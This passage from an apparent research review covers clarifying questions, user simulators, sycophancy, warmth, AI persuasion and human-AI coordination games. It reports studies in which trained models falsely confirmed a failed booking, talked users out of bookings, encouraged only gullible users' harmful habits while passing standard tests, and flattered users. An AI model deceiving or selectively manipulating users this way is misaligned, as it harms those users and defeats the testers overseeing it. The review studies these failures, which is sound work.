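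How much a question helps also depends on how well the assistant can use the reply, and this ability changes during training. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the predictions, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. With updates, their version of Qwen3-4B had the highest average in all ten test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, and correctly judged whether an instruction was incomplete 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. In two other settings it led by less than a point, which is smaller than the variation between its own runs.

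They also retrained InfoPO on the same model. It scored 35.4% on travel planning, below the 42.3% of plain GRPO, whereas Kong and colleagues had found it ahead of every rival training method on that task. The two teams used different settings, so it is hard to say how much an information reward helps in general. CLEAT is limited in practice because it has to replay the same conversation with the same user many times, which nobody can do with a real person.

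### How well existing models ask

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested models released in 2025 and 2026 on the RegretBench benchmark. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous request, and the model can ask up to five questions before it answers. It scores 1 for finding the intended meaning, with deductions for the text it produces and for useless questions. Regret is how far the model's score falls below that of a reference strategy. Normalised regret is 0 when the model matches that strategy and 1 when it does no better than the best immediate answer.

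| Model | Found the right meaning | Clarifying turns | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| GPT 5 Mini | 77.4% | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.0 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest regret, lost more than half the benefit that good questioning could have provided. Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning slightly more often than GPT 4.1, but took so many turns that it gained almost nothing over answering immediately. In product search, none of the three models tested did noticeably better than an immediate recommendation. When users gave vague or contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash took about twice as many turns and still found the right meaning less often.

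In the *CollabLLM* tests of early 2025, GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 15% of ambiguous questions. Most models on RegretBench ask about once per conversation, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that assistants increasingly ask before they answer. The benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a general reluctance to ask seems to be a smaller problem than it was. Choosing the right question and knowing when to stop asking remain difficult. RegretBench leaves out requests that need no clarification. It also penalizes the assistant's words but not the user's effort, so a six-word question that takes ten minutes to answer would receive only a small penalty.

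### Users who always know what they want

Nearly all of these gains come from conversations in which a language model plays the user. The researchers give the model a goal, and it usually answers questions about that goal patiently and accurately. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) examines the simulated user in τ-bench, the customer-service test that Deng and colleagues adapted, and finds that this user cannot decline its assigned goal. A real customer who has already answered four questions may give up and leave.

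*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench. The simulated users gave more positive feedback, and using a more capable model did not necessarily make them more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which more realistic simulated users substantially lowered assistants' scores. According to *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulator that scores well on the usual tests of realism may still give feedback of little use for judging an assistant.

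InfoPO's results suggest that the choice of simulated user can affect scores more than the choice of training method. On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, it beat the best rival training method by about 0.01. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, with no further training, raised its score from 0.173 to 0.215.

### What questions do to real people

Wu and colleagues tested their assistant with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement, starting with only a rough idea of what they wanted. Those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the untrained one and finished in 10.4% less time. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions made people slower, and one participant complained that it kept repeating itself. The ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from better questions and how much from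 the trained assistant's suggestions, but they suggest that asking can help people whose goals are still vague.

One participant liked the trained assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of". A question that does this helps a person form a goal rather than revealing one they already have. The information rewards of Deng and Li and their colleagues don't cover this case, because they need a correct goal or answer to measure progress towards. A question can also steer the person's choice. For example, a cook offered onion or tomato soup may never consider mushroom.

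People may also change their minds after answering. If there is a 10% chance of this, a reply can raise the assistant's confidence to at most 0.9, and with the original costs a question is worth asking only when confidence is below 0.8. It may be better to ask some questions after the person has seen a draft. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested CLEAT with real users or changing goals.

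Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations then broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week delivery when the lock had to be installed within one week.

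People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the other group accepted 39%. They were especially likely to miss a fault in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

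They also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76% compared with 61%. This was partly reasonable, because their recommendations matched the preferences they had given, while the other group's matched only by chance. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty recommendations was about the same in both groups, so answering questions seems to have made people more accepting of both kinds without making them worse at telling good advice from bad.

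The asking rule leaves this effect out. If an assistant makes errors in 20% of its answers and people accept 39% of those errors, 7.8% of answers lead to an accepted error. If people accept 52% instead, the error rate has to fall to 15% to keep that figure the same. In this example, asking reduces accepted errors only if it eliminates more than a quarter of the assistant's errors.

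## The view that machines should not imitate human social behaviour

People who had answered an assistant's questions felt better understood, and then accepted more of its mistakes. Critics of human-like machines see a general danger in this, because a system that seems considerate gains trust that its work may not deserve. They argue that designers should therefore build plain, efficient tools and leave warmth and reciprocity to people.

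The argument has four premises, and someone could accept any of them without the others. A machine has nothing at stake when it returns a favour, so a show of reciprocity misleads people. Rewarding a machine for gaining people's approval teaches it to flatter them. A detailed model of someone's aims can be used to steer that person. A plain tool is easier to predict and correct than a machine that imitates social behaviour.

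### Favours with nothing at stake

Between people, a favour is evidence of goodwill because it costs something. Suppose half of your colleagues care about you. Those who care will cover a shift for you nine times in ten, and those who don't will do it three times in ten. When a colleague covers a shift, the probability that they care rises from 0.5 to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

A machine trained to cover every shift would do so whether or not it had anything resembling care, so covering a shift is no evidence that it cares. Someone who interprets the machine as they would a colleague will still treat the favour as evidence of care.

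*How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) describes a talk in which the psychologist Molly Crockett said that a game in which people can share $10 with an anonymous stranger captures only a "narrow sliver" of human generosity. An agent that matched people's choices in such a game might therefore have little else in common with a generous person.

This premise mainly concerns how people interpret behaviour. People have weaker social preferences towards machines than towards each other, so many may not take a machine's favour as a sign of goodwill. Reciprocity also need not mislead anyone, because an agent that openly follows tit-for-tat gives its partner a reason to cooperate without pretending to care. The premise therefore counts against presenting a trained habit as concern, but not against conditional cooperation.

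### Does warmth cause errors?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendly manner reduces accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

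The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and then agrees. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics showed little change except in the smallest model, so a developer relying on these tests could miss the problem.

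Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth was to blame. They trained three open models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by about the same amount either way:

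| Questions about | Change with original replies | Change with warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| General knowledge | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medicine | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

The two results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues made the cold comparison only with their three largest models, while at least two of Shi and colleagues' models had just 8 billion parameters. Small models may lose skills more easily in retraining. Rewriting replies to be direct and concise may also improve accuracy, compared with leaving them unchanged.

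In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that matched the skills they were testing. Making every reply warm this time left scores in mathematics and logic nearly intact, but it lowered a measure of honesty under pressure in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. They also matched the tone to the task, with direct replies for mathematics, firm ones for questions that invite flattery, and warm ones only for emotional support. The honesty score then fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the other. This is much stronger evidence against using a warm tone for everything than against using one at all.

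### Comfort in place of help

A warm answer can be free of errors and still not give someone the help they asked for. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, give the example of a person who has just lost their job, has two months of savings, is scared and asks what to do first. A good reply might acknowledge the fear and tell them to file for unemployment benefits that day, while a poor one might only reassure them that they are not alone. Raters distinguish the two by imagining the reply without its supportive sentences and judging whether the rest still answers the question.

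The study scored 4,134 answers from 18 models to 230 invented requests. Some requests involved a fact that ruled out the obvious answer, such as a missed eligibility deadline. For these requests, the share of answers that gave reassurance instead of useful advice ranged from 0% to 37.7% across models. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, generally gave fewer such answers.

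Training can also reduce the problem. When a request combined distress with a hard fact, an early version of the open model OLMo-2 offered comfort instead of help 52.3% of the time. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it did so 13.8% of the time. An assistant can therefore learn to serve a person's goal even when the person is upset, and objections to imitating warmth don't necessarily apply to inferring a person's goals.

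### Rewarding approval

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe conflicts and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

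Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a flattering model or a disapproving one. Those who talked to the flattering model were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

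The experiment had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from people softening after criticism. It also measured intentions right after one conversation, and people may act differently later. But the preference for flattery matters for training, because training a model on users' approval rewards it for flattering them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this incentive by training a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the failure. Admitting the error tended to get a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

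The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Mixing in safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

No real people gave ratings in these experiments. There is some evidence from a real product, though. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over concerns about sycophancy. An assistant that habitually agrees may also negotiate poorly on its user's behalf.

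The premise that rewarding approval leads to flattery therefore has good support, but the effect depends on who gives the approval and what they can see. The training that improved OLMo-2 also relied on judgements about which answer was better. Someone who can see that the booking failed has no reason to reward a false confirmation. A reward for actually getting the user a ticket would remove the incentive to lie, as in an assistance game.

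### Knowing someone well enough to steer them

Williams and colleagues also showed how a model might use information about a person against them. In simulated therapy conversations, users described temptations such as drug use. Most were independent, but a minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

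Training can reward a model for harming some users if it can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose susceptible users give a rating of 1 for encouraging their bad habits and 0 for good advice, and all other users do the opposite. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that treats everyone alike averages 0.98 by giving good advice and 0.02 by encouraging bad habits, so training favours good advice. A model that can identify the susceptible users can average 1 by encouraging bad habits only in them, so the extra 0.02 comes entirely from the people it harms.

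Defenders of socially aware machines reply that the harm comes from rewarding models for users' approval, not from understanding people. That fits the failed booking, where the model could deceive every user in the same way without any information about them. In the therapy conversations, however, rewarding approval was harmful because the model could also identify susceptible users. If the reward had depended on users' welfare, the same ability could have helped the model treat those users with extra care.

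Research on political persuasion provides less support for the fear that AI systems will steer people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In text conversations about British policy, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI systems raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

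The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they provided, not from insight into the listener. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups they compared, the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in effect, and counting only the accurate claims predicted the effect less well. The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

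In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday use. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot and asked those who already had an AI assistant to bring over a document describing their preferences. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

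| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Change in overall attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Typical length of the persuasive text | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The effect of covert persuasion on support for the payment was too small to distinguish from zero, although its effect on overall attitude was just detectable. One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the topic. But users whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities received over twice as many persuasive messages and still changed their views no more than others. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and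 was less willing to keep using it.

Open persuasion can therefore be powerful, but brief covert remarks seem to have little effect, even from a familiar assistant. Neither experiment compared the same chatbot with and without knowledge of the person, so neither shows how much that knowledge adds. Politics also comes up rarely, whereas an assistant that books flights or recommends products could steer its user with every request. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from language models daily for five days. Those with personalised models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information, so personalisation can affect people's relationship with a model even if it doesn't change their political opinions.

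### Would a plain tool be safer?

A clear advantage of a plain tool is that it is easier to test. If a tool responds to everyone in the same way, a tester can find its faults by asking the same questions a user would. The model that targeted 2% of simulated users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language. A tester who tried it with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible ones.

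Predictable habits can also help people work around a machine's faults. Carroll and colleagues thought this was why people did better with self-play agents than a simulated partner did. But these are indirect reasons to expect a plain assistant to be easier to correct. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their cold models were more accurate than their warm ones, but they did not measure whether people could predict or correct the cold models more easily.

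A plain tone does not protect people from flattery. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Flattery made people feel more justified and less willing to make amends, and the style made no detectable difference to either effect. In a further experiment, flattery affected people more when they thought the adviser was objective, so a machine-like manner might make flattery more convincing. People also often took neutral replies as approval, which makes it difficult to stay neutral.

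Efficiency also does not ensure that a tool gives people what they want. Ariel and Laban also tested requests from people who were distressed and wanted only emotional support. Some models offered unrequested solutions in up to 41.9% of these cases, including models that almost never offered comfort in place of practical help. The kitchen agent that ruined its partner's tomato soup with onions was an efficient cook with no human-like manner.

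## Evidence on whether reward, partners or missing norms explain the failure

A team's score is weak evidence of cooperation in a cooking game where one player can do most of the work. In an experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played with an AI agent preferred to deliver dishes rather than put onions in the pot, but this division of labour made no visible difference to the score. To find out why agents ignore their partners, researchers need a measure of cooperation that doesn't depend on the score.

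### Counting what changes hands

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose a measure called constructive interdependence. They describe each action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent when

facts made true by the giver's action ⊆ facts required by the receiver's action

Putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, and picking the onion up requires it to be true. The handover is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and has not just been passed back and forth, meaning that the giver does not get it back in the same state and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

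Biswas and colleagues tested four agents that had trained with varied partners to maximise the task reward: Fictitious Co-Play, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, MEP and COLE. They ran the tests in Counter Circuit, a kitchen where either cook can make soup alone, and in another kitchen where neither can.

In Counter Circuit, the agents first played with a program that kept putting onions on the counter for them to cook. They left between 76% and 100% of these onions unused. COLE averaged 0.6 constructive handovers, compared with about 4.4 if it had followed the joint plan. MEP averaged 0.83 according to the results table and 1.83 according to the text, both far below the 6.6 that the joint plan would have produced.

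The two agents that used none of the onions also delivered no soup. An agent that only ignored its partner should still have been able to cook alone, so something about this partner seems to have disrupted their cooking. The training gaps that *OvercookedV2* describes could be the cause, although filling such gaps was not enough in the newer kitchens.

COLE seems to have a different problem. When it played Counter Circuit with a copy of itself, it made 10.2 constructive handovers and scored 120 points. It had therefore learned to pass and receive things, but it hardly did so with the scripted partner. The habit seems specific to partners like itself, as the training-partner explanation predicts. Hidden-Utility Self-Play also scored 120 with a copy of itself but made only 1.8 constructive handovers, so the task reward did not favor COLE's way of working.

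### What the agents did with people

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 36 people, including five for a pilot. They counted how often a person put something down that the agent could have used, and how often the agent left it there. These are the averages:

| Agent | Score, cooperation optional | Constructive handovers | Offers unused | Score, cooperation required | Constructive handovers | Offers unused |
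|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive handovers was 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional. The layout explains much of the higher figure. Each soup in that kitchen needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, so earning the 20 points for a soup normally takes four handovers. All four averages in the table are close to four handovers per soup. The agents cooperated there because they could not score otherwise, so their cooperation is not evidence that they understood their partners better.

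In Counter Circuit, average handovers per soup ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9. Fictitious Co-Play had the highest average but the lowest score. Ranking these agents by score would therefore show very little about how well they cooperated.

The proportion of unused offers also needs a baseline, because Biswas and colleagues count an onion on the counter as a possible offer even if the person only wanted to free their hands. Even in the kitchen where agents had to use the counter, they left about 40% of offers unused. Making cooperation optional raised that share by 32 to 62 percentage points, depending on the agent.

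These results count against the idea that varied training partners are enough to make an agent respond to offers. They don't rule out a lack of suitable partners as an explanation, because a varied pool may contain few partners that pass onions or pick them up. They also fit the reward explanation, since all four agents had trained on task reward alone.

Newer agents may do better. The agent in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* outscored Fictitious Co-Play and MEP when playing with people in Counter Circuit, but the researchers did not count handovers. Kang and colleagues measured collisions and how smoothly the players worked together, but not whether the agent used what people put down. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) ran its human study only in kitchens where a high score requires cooperation, so it did not test the situation where the older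 agents ignored the most offers.

### Paying agents for handovers

To see whether a different reward would help, Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents, leaving out COLE, with

reward = task reward + 0.3 × teamwork reward

where the teamwork reward measured constructive interdependence. Over 5 million steps of training, the agents made steadily more constructive handovers. With the original reward, the number hardly changed. Task scores were about the same with either reward.

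As expected, agents made more handovers when they earned points for them, but their task scores didn't change. If these agents had been stuck in a shadowed equilibrium, as in the earlier onion relay, the extra reward should have helped them escape and deliver more soup. The unchanged scores fit better with the agents being indifferent because both ways of cooking earned about the same. Their training partners may also have been unable to make good use of the relay.

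The evidence comes from training curves, and no people played with the retrained agents. Constructive handovers can also be a misleading measure of how well partners adapt to each other. An agent that always grabbed the nearest onion would make many, while two cooks who each looked after one pot and kept out of each other's way would make none, even if they were adapting carefully.

### Who crosses first?

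Another explanation is that machines lack the social norms, or shared expectations about how each person should act, that people use to coordinate. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player can only speed up, slow down or keep going, and a game lasts about six seconds.

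Both players start with 50 points and lose about 17 for each second they spend changing speed, until the 50 are gone. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, both lose their points and receive a penalty, 100 for the vehicle and 150 for the pedestrian. If the vehicle accelerates for one second and crosses first while the pedestrian keeps a steady speed, the pair earn about 133 points. If one in ten such games ended in a collision instead, the average would fall to 95. Avoiding collisions therefore affects the score far more than slightly reducing the time spent changing speed.

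Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 games between people, with 96 participants, and compared the games that went well with those that went badly. They identified three principles:

- The outcome should become predictable early. A neural network estimates the chances that the pedestrian crosses first, that the vehicle does, or that they collide. Uncertainty is the entropy of these chances, −Σ p log₂ p. It is 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each.
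- The players' priorities should be complementary. The researchers estimated each player's social value orientation from their movements. In good games, the two angles added up to about 90°, with one player pressing ahead and the other yielding.
- Both players should recognise who has the advantage. The one who is closer or faster should usually go first, and the vehicle can be a little more assertive because its collision penalty is smaller.

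They then tested four prompts on five small, fast language models. The baseline prompt described only the game. A second also asked the model to predict the other player's movement before acting, a third told it to fear collisions more than it valued crossing, and a fourth explained the three principles.

The models were too slow to play live, so they took over recorded human games for two seconds at a time. With the baseline prompt, four of the five raised the estimated risk of collision above the human level. The fifth lowered it but also crossed first less often. With the norms prompt, three models brought the risk below the human level without reducing their chance of crossing first.

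For a live test, Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each prompt. Twenty-four people each played 72 games with these agents, believing that their opponents might be human. The published ratios imply roughly these average scores:

| Who played | First player | Human opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with baseline prompt | 21 | 9 | 30 |
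| Agent told to predict the other player | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Agent told to avoid risk | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| Agent given the norms | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| Two people | 42 | 42 | 84 |

Together, the agent given the norms and its human opponent scored 43% more than two people playing each other. Most of the gain went to the human opponent, who scored about 26 points more than a player in the human pairs, while the agent scored about 10 more. But the agent told to avoid risk and its human opponent also outscored the human pairs, by about 28%, so much of the improvement over human play was possible without the norms.

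The prompt to predict the other player helped the agent more than it helped the person. This agent earned about as much as the one told to avoid risk, but its opponents earned only about half as much. Predicting what someone will do evidently does not ensure that an agent will be considerate of them. This result is weak evidence against goal inference, though, because the prompt covered only movement over the next second and the players' goals were never in doubt.

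The comparison also favoured the norms prompt, which included running estimates of the uncertainty and of both players' social value orientations, and stated whether the model's starting position gave it an advantage. The other prompts provided only the raw positions, speeds and times. To separate the effects of the norms and the extra information, the researchers would have to give the same estimates to every agent. The human benchmark may also have been low, because participants' pay depended on how they ranked against one another. That gave them a reason to compete even when cooperation would have earned both players more points.

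### Why imitation did less well

An agent might learn norms by copying people if their behavior reflects those norms. Yang and colleagues trained four agents on recorded human decisions and had them play against the agents trained with the four prompts. None of the imitators matched the agent given the norms. The imitator trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range of games. They suggest that its training data lacked examples of how people recover when coordination starts to fail.

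These results are evidence against relying on imitation alone, as is AssistanceZero's lead over an imitating assistant in the building game. However, the crossing game's imitators played only with other programs, so their scores don't show how well they would have worked with people.

Recognising who had the advantage was especially useful when an agent played with a copy of itself. Without this ability, the two agents tended to choose the same role, so both pressed ahead or both held back. If both can see that one is closer to the crossing, the same rule gives them different roles. The ring kitchen has no such obvious cue, so agents there need another way to choose between clockwise and anticlockwise.

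### The same partners with a different reward

A supplementary experiment in Yang and colleagues' study comes closer to separating reward from training partners. They trained two agents by reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and the same starting network, which already imitated human play. Both agents met opponents drawn at random from a pool of programs that copied people or language models. One agent's reward concerned only its own progress and score. The other's was

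reward = reweighted baseline + 0.010 × rise in joint payoff / 100 − 0.010 × excess uncertainty − 0.020 × |sum of angles − 90| / 90

Uncertainty counted as excess once its running total passed 5.27, the threshold that the researchers had derived from human games.

During training, the estimated chance of collision stayed at about 0.15 with the baseline reward but fell to about 0.05 with the norm reward. The sum of the two players' angles settled at 75° with the baseline reward and 90° with the norm reward. In a tournament of ten programs, the agent with the norm reward had the highest individual score and the highest total. The baseline agent also scored fairly well, but largely by lowering its opponents' scores.

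Both agents had the same varied partners, so the partners cannot explain the difference. Only one player can win the bonus for crossing first, so a selfish agent has a reason to push ahead. The result is good evidence that varied partners do not make up for a selfish reward when the players' interests conflict. It is much weaker evidence about the kitchen, where both cooks already receive the same points.

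The experiment does not isolate the effect of the norms either, because the new reward also counted the opponent's payoff and doubled the weight on the risk of collision. An agent with only those two changes might have done just as well. The formula has no separate term for recognising who has the advantage. All the opponents in the tournament were programs, and most came from the same sources as the training pool.

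The norms came from one small game in which players follow fixed paths and control only their speed. The threshold of 5.27 and the method of calculating angles from speeds have no direct equivalent in a kitchen. A designer could still apply the general ideas, for example by having the agent leave the nearest pot to a partner who is about to reach it.

### Giving an agent the norm in words

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) changed the objective without changing the partners an agent could practise with. They told language models to write a program that would play a cooperative game well with partners written independently. The models had up to two hours to write the program, test it with copies of itself and improve it.

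In all six *OvercookedV2* kitchens tested, such programs scored higher with unfamiliar partners than earlier methods did. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 172 points with a copy of themselves and 36 with agents from other training runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 points with a copy and 191 with unfamiliar partners.

The researchers also asked the models to maximise the score with a copy instead, and selected the final program by that score. With this goal, more capable models scored higher with copies, but the gap between their scores with copies and with strangers also grew. The learner's goal therefore partly determines whether practising with copies produces private habits.

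This is evidence that the objective plays a role, though it rewarded compatibility rather than concern for the partner. The language models may also have had prior knowledge of how people usually coordinate. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote alternative partners to test its program, so there was some variety among partners.

Chirra and colleagues tested norms more directly in Hanabi by giving the models a written set of conventions that human players use. They then paired the programs with a bot that follows those conventions and with bots trained on records of human games:

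| Model that wrote the program | Bot that follows the conventions: without them, with them | Bots trained on human games: without them, with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4, 18.5 | 15.5, 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.4, 18.2 | 18.6, 17.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.1, 20.0 | 17.0, 17.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.9, 20.3 | 19.3, 18.2 |

Knowing the conventions helped every program when it played with the bot that followed them. With the other bots, the changes were small, and two of the four were for the worse. The tests included no human players, but they suggest that an explicit norm helps mainly when the partner shares it, so an agent still has to work out which norms a particular person follows.

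Combining norms with practice also worked well. The researchers trained a neural network by self-play while encouraging it to choose the same moves as a program that used the conventions. With Astra's program as the guide, the network scored 22.0 with the bot that followed the conventions and 21.8 with the bots trained on human games, higher than any of the programs in the table.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

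A more decisive test would vary reward, training partners and norms independently in the same kitchen. Counter Circuit would suit it because cooperation there is optional. Researchers could train eight agents, one for each combination of these choices:

- a reward for soup alone, or for soup and constructive handovers
- training with copies, or with a varied pool in which many partners pass onions and pick them up
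- no stated norm, or a rule that an onion in the middle of the counter is for the other cook.

All eight agents should start from the same network and train for the same number of steps. To give an agent the rule, the researchers could encourage it to match a program that follows the rule, as in the Hanabi experiment. They would then pair each agent with people it had never met.

The people would need private instructions. In some games, they would put onions down for the agent to cook. In others, they would put an onion down to free their hands and come back for it. The researchers would count how many of the offered onions the agent took and how many of the others it left alone.

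| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The reward | The handover reward makes agents take more offered onions, even after training with copies |
| The training partners | The varied pool does so, even with a reward for soup alone |
| Missing norms | The rule does so, but mainly with people who follow it |
| Missing inference | Agents may take more onions, but they take those the person still wants as readily as those on offer |

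The researchers should also vary how much time the relay saves. If it saves none, the agent loses nothing by ignoring an offer, so they can't infer much about whether it noticed. If the relay saves a lot of time and the agent still leaves the onions, indifference is no longer a good explanation. The causes may also depend on each other. A handover reward might work only when the training pool contains partners who respond, in which case changing only the reward or only the partners would make that factor look unimportant.

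## Evidence on whether models act on what they know about people

Unlike the kitchen agent, a language model can answer questions about what its partner wants or will do, so researchers can compare its answers with its behaviour. If the answer is right and the behaviour is wrong, better inference about the partner alone won't fix the problem.

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict or report what another agent believes, wants or will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose one's own actions well in response to another agent's behaviour. Riemer and colleagues argue that most tests of language models measure only literal theory of mind, because the tests were designed for people, who usually act on their predictions.

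### Predicting a move and answering it badly

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a program that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by regret:

regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points earned) / number of rounds

If the program always plays rock, a player who always plays paper earns 1 point per round. A player who chooses at random averages 0, so a regret of 1 is no better than chance.

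| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played no better than chance. Common open models tended to choose the three moves about equally often. This is the equilibrium strategy because no opponent can exploit it, but it gains no advantage against an opponent whose play never changes.

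Llama 3 70B did not always choose the best response even when Riemer and colleagues told it which move its partner was about to make. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple learning program. Stressing that it should maximise its reward lowered the figure to 0.15, and also removing the table of payoffs from the prompt lowered it to 0.10. They suspect that these models have trouble reasoning over long prompts. If they are right, the model is mainly failing to work out what follows from the facts it has, rather than disregarding its partner.

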